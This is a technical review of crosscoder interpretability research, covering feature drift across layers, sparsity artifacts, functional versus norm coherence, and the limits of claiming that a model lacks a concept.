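*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) finds the same drift using labelled concepts instead of crosscoder latents. It followed 17 concepts through 29 models and scored how well each concept's direction was preserved across the layers where the model assembles the concept. The average score was 0.285, compared with 0.970 for a direction that does not rotate. The exact figure depends on how the method divides the layers into regions, because a direction has more room to rotate in a longer region. Still, the gap is large, which makes it unlikely that drift is just a product of crosscoder training.

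### Before and after an MLP

To find out where new features come from, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. The encoder read only the stream, while the decoder had to rebuild both. When the researchers compared each latent's two decoder norms, the latents fell into three clear groups:

| Group | Decoder norm in the stream before the MLP | Decoder norm in the MLP output |
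|---|---|---|
| Before only | High | Near zero |
| Shared | Substantial | Substantial |
| Newly computed | Near zero | High |

Because the encoder read only the stream, the researchers could work out which earlier latents activated each newly computed one. For example, one new latent fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents that each fired on one of these words in certain contexts. The researchers say they often saw specific latents feeding a more abstract one in this way, but they did not count how often.

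The shared latents may explain drift. Their directions before and after the MLP were only weakly correlated on average, with a lot of variation. An MLP may therefore read a feature along one direction and write it along another, which rotates the feature's overall direction in the residual stream. If the stream holds a component of length 1 and the MLP adds an equal one at right angles to it, the sum has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original direction.

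### A decoder norm of zero is not proof of absence

The sparsity penalty can reduce a latent's decoder norm to zero even where its concept is present. The latents in the "newly computed" group, which have almost no norm in the stream before the MLP, therefore do not by themselves show that their concepts are absent there. Suppose a concept's component has length 0.30 at layer 5 and 0.04 at layer 12. With λ = 0.1 and a latent whose activation is 1 whenever the concept is present, the best decoder norms are 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 at layer 5 and zero at layer 12.

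Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this problem in crosscoders that compare two models. Lindsey and colleagues had trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and had again found three groups of latents, one specific to each model and one shared by both. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model.

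The researchers then tested how well these latents explained the base model's activations. Many of the concepts were in the base model too. In some cases, the penalty had pushed the base model's decoder norm to zero. In others, the crosscoder had used different latents for the base model's version of the concept, and sometimes the two versions had exactly the same direction.

Both problems became much less common with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens instead of penalising decoder norms. Minder and colleagues conclude that the neat division into three groups came from the old loss.

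Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in the MLP experiment, so some of its "newly computed" latents may represent concepts that were already faintly present in the stream. Minder and colleagues compared models rather than sites within a model, so their results don't show how common this is across sites. A simple check would be to train a probe on the stream before the MLP, using the latent's activity as the label.

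### Does a latent use all the layers it writes to?

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether crosscoder latents really combine information from several layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on four models, reading the residual stream after eight consecutive layers near the middle of each:

| Model | Layers read (counting from 0) | Total layers |
|---|---|---|
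| GPT-2 Small | 2–9 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 8–15 | 24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8–15 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9–16 | 26 |

The crosscoders used BatchTopK with an average of 64 active latents per token, so the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues found should be less of a problem here.

The researchers measured each latent in two ways. Norm coherence describes how widely a latent's decoder norms are spread:

norm coherence = (sum of the decoder norms over all layers) / (largest decoder norm)

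Functional coherence describes how widely the latent's input is spread. For each layer, the researchers set that layer's input to zero and measured the average relative change in the latent's activation, Sₗ. Then:

functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L) / (largest Sₗ)

Each measure runs from 1, when only one layer matters, to L, when all layers matter equally. Here is an invented latent in a crosscoder with three layers. Its activation value is 1, and its encoder gets 0.8 of that from the first layer and 0.1 from each of the others:

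| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum / largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Change when the layer's input is zero | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.25 |

Judged by its decoder norms, the latent belongs to nearly all three layers, but its activation depends almost entirely on the first.

Demou and colleagues found a similar gap in real crosscoders. On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2. They describe the lower score as a dependence on about two layers, which is a reasonable shorthand, but a latent would also score about 2 if it depended completely on one layer and changed by 14% when any one of the other seven was removed.

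### Worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models

The researchers also tested how well single latents could classify text by language, profession, news topic, programming language, product category and the sentiment of a review. For each class, they chose the latent with the best F1 on training examples and scored it on new ones. This is close to what an auditor does when looking for one latent per concept. The last two columns show versions of their proposed repair:

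| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Shared factors | Shared factors and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did slightly better than the SAE on GPT-2 Small and much worse on the other three models. Its reconstruction error was larger on all four. On Gemma 2 2B, for instance, its mean squared error was 3.29, compared with 1.58 for the SAE.

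These results don't contradict the lower loss that Lindsey and colleagues reported, because the two comparisons were set up differently. Lindsey and colleagues gave the crosscoder and the SAEs the same total number of latents, while Demou and colleagues gave each dictionary the same settings. Under those settings, a crosscoder has to rebuild eight vectors with about 64 active latents, while an SAE has 64 to rebuild one. This limit can't fully explain the crosscoders' worse results, though, because the repaired crosscoders had the same limit and did much better.

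On Gemma 2 2B, the best latent for review sentiment scored 71.1 in the SAE, 36.6 in the standard crosscoder and 93.3 in the crosscoder with shared factors. A researcher who searched only the standard crosscoder might have concluded that Gemma's middle layers don't represent sentiment, even though the crosscoder with shared factors, which covers the same eight layers, had an excellent latent for it.

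### Shared factors and hidden layers

In a standard crosscoder, a latent's weights at one layer are independent of its weights at the next. Demou and colleagues suggest that this is part of the problem, because training has to discover the same feature again at every layer. They replaced the independent weights with combinations of shared factors. In the simpler of the two versions they tried, the weight that connects entry j of layer l's activation vector to latent i is:

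weight(j, i, l) = Σᵣ Aⱼᵣ Bᵢᵣ Cₗᵣ

Each r is a shared pattern. Aⱼᵣ gives its direction in activation space, Cₗᵣ gives its strength at each layer, and Bᵢᵣ gives how much latent i uses it. Updating a shared pattern during training therefore affects many latents and layers at once. The main results use a more flexible version, a tensor ring, in which a pattern's strength across layers can depend on the latent. The researchers chose the number of patterns so that the repaired and standard crosscoders had about the same number of parameters.

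The other change is layer masking. For each training token, the researchers hid each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5%, but the crosscoder still had to rebuild all eight. At least one layer was hidden for about a third of tokens (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%). A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours latents that can use several.

On Pythia-410M, neither change alone raised functional coherence much, but together they roughly doubled it. The researchers suggest that masking only adjusts weights at layers a latent already uses, while shared factors let the latent spread to new layers.

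In the repaired crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the latents with the highest functional coherence responded to meaningful groups of words, such as verbs of advocacy (7.1) and American states and cities (6.9). Those with the lowest responded to digits or closing brackets (both 1.0). Norm coherence was between 5.5 and 7.4 for every example, so it didn't separate these two groups of latents.

A language model then judged whether each latent represented a semantic concept or a surface pattern. For Gemma, the number of semantic latents rose from 405 in the standard crosscoder to 3,319 in the one with both changes. The researchers didn't report this count for shared factors alone, so we can't tell whether higher coherence caused the increase.

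### What low functional coherence shows

Demou and colleagues interpret low functional coherence as a failure to learn cross-layer features. I think this conclusion is too strong, because a latent may need only one layer to detect a concept that is present in many. If layer 10 is enough to detect that a token is a digit, the encoder doesn't need to read layers 9 and 11, and the decoder can still rebuild the digit's component at all three. The digit latent had this profile, with a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8.

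Lindsey and colleagues tried a crosscoder that works this way by design, in which each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. Its functional coherence would always be 1, but they found it promising for tracing how a model computes its output.

A latent can also have low functional coherence when the model does split a feature across layers. In the example with p, q and r, a latent for p needed only the residual stream after layer 11. If the crosscoder had read MLP outputs instead, the latent would have needed the outputs of both layers. Functional coherence would therefore be a better test of cross-layer superposition on MLP outputs, where Demou and colleagues did not try it.

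Masking may even work against features whose information is split across layers. It favors latents that can still be computed when any one layer is masked, which is possible when several layers hold the same information. When each layer holds a different part, masking one makes p and q look alike again.

The probing scores are another reason to doubt that low coherence was the main problem. On Pythia-410M, shared factors alone left functional coherence at about 2, the same as in the standard crosscoder, but raised F1 from 47.4 to 74.3. Adding masking doubled coherence but lowered F1 to 68.1. Masking lowered F1 on all four models. In another test on Pythia-410M, stronger masking raised coherence to about 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points. The paper's headline results, a gain of 10–30 points in F1 and a doubling of coherence, therefore come from different versions of the repair.

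Standard crosscoders can have poor latents for concepts that are easy to find with other dictionaries, and this problem does not show up in the decoder norms, so failing to find a concept with a standard crosscoder does not show that the model lacks it. The evidence for the repair is promising but thin. Demou and colleagues trained each version once per model, with one dictionary size and one method of making latents sparse. Their crosscoders covered only eight middle layers, and they did not test any over attention and MLP outputs together. They also acknowledge that the judge does not always reliably distinguish meaning from surface patterns.

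*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) comes closer to covering everything inside a layer. Its crosscoder reads 17 points in a small four-layer model of children's stories, including the residual stream before and after every attention and MLP block, but it does not read the blocks' outputs separately. The researchers substituted the crosscoder's reconstruction at one MLP at a time and measured how much of the model's performance remained, compared with removing that MLP's contribution. The share fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. This crosscoder had only 1,536 latents, so a larger one might do better. Even so, the result shows that one dictionary can cover some layers well and others very badly, so an auditor should check the score for each layer before relying on a failed search.

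### Structure in the data that the model does not use

All of these dictionaries learn to rebuild activations, and activations reflect patterns in the data as well as the model's own computation. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, argues that a dictionary may therefore find "features of the activations" that the model itself doesn't use. In one of its examples, a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, but every pair in the data falls on a complicated curve. A dictionary trained on the activations could learn latents for stretches of the curve, even though nothing the model computes depends on the curve.

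Training the dictionary on more layers doesn't solve this. If the next layer only rotates the two numbers, it contains the same curve, and a crosscoder could learn latents for the curve with high decoder norms at both layers. The essay lists crosscoders among the methods that use more information about the model, but its authors doubt that the basic version of any public method handles all of their examples.

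Another example in the essay describes a situation that could lead to a false claim of absence. Suppose a model represents an object's colour and shape separately, and the data contain blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. A single "blue square" latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than separate latents for colour and shape, just as one latent for a line of white discs did in Othello. Over L layers, the sum-of-norms loss makes both penalties L times as large, so training a crosscoder favours the combined latent, as training an SAE does. Someone looking for a "blue" latent might find only "blue square" and "blue circle", even though the model represents colour separately.

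High interpretability scores don't rule out this problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAEs on trained models and on models with random weights, and warns that such scores can reflect simple statistics of the training text. The same objection applies to the language-model judgements that Demou and colleagues collected.

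Finding the same latent in repeated training runs is not enough either. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on maths problems. The crosscoder latents specific to one version were reproducible across random seeds. But in 100 paired tests, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with random changes of the same size, though 100 tests could miss a small effect.

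Minder and colleagues found crosscoder latents that affect a chat model's predictions. They added latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens scored in each response, the more chat-specific half of the selected latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. But over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as the part it did.
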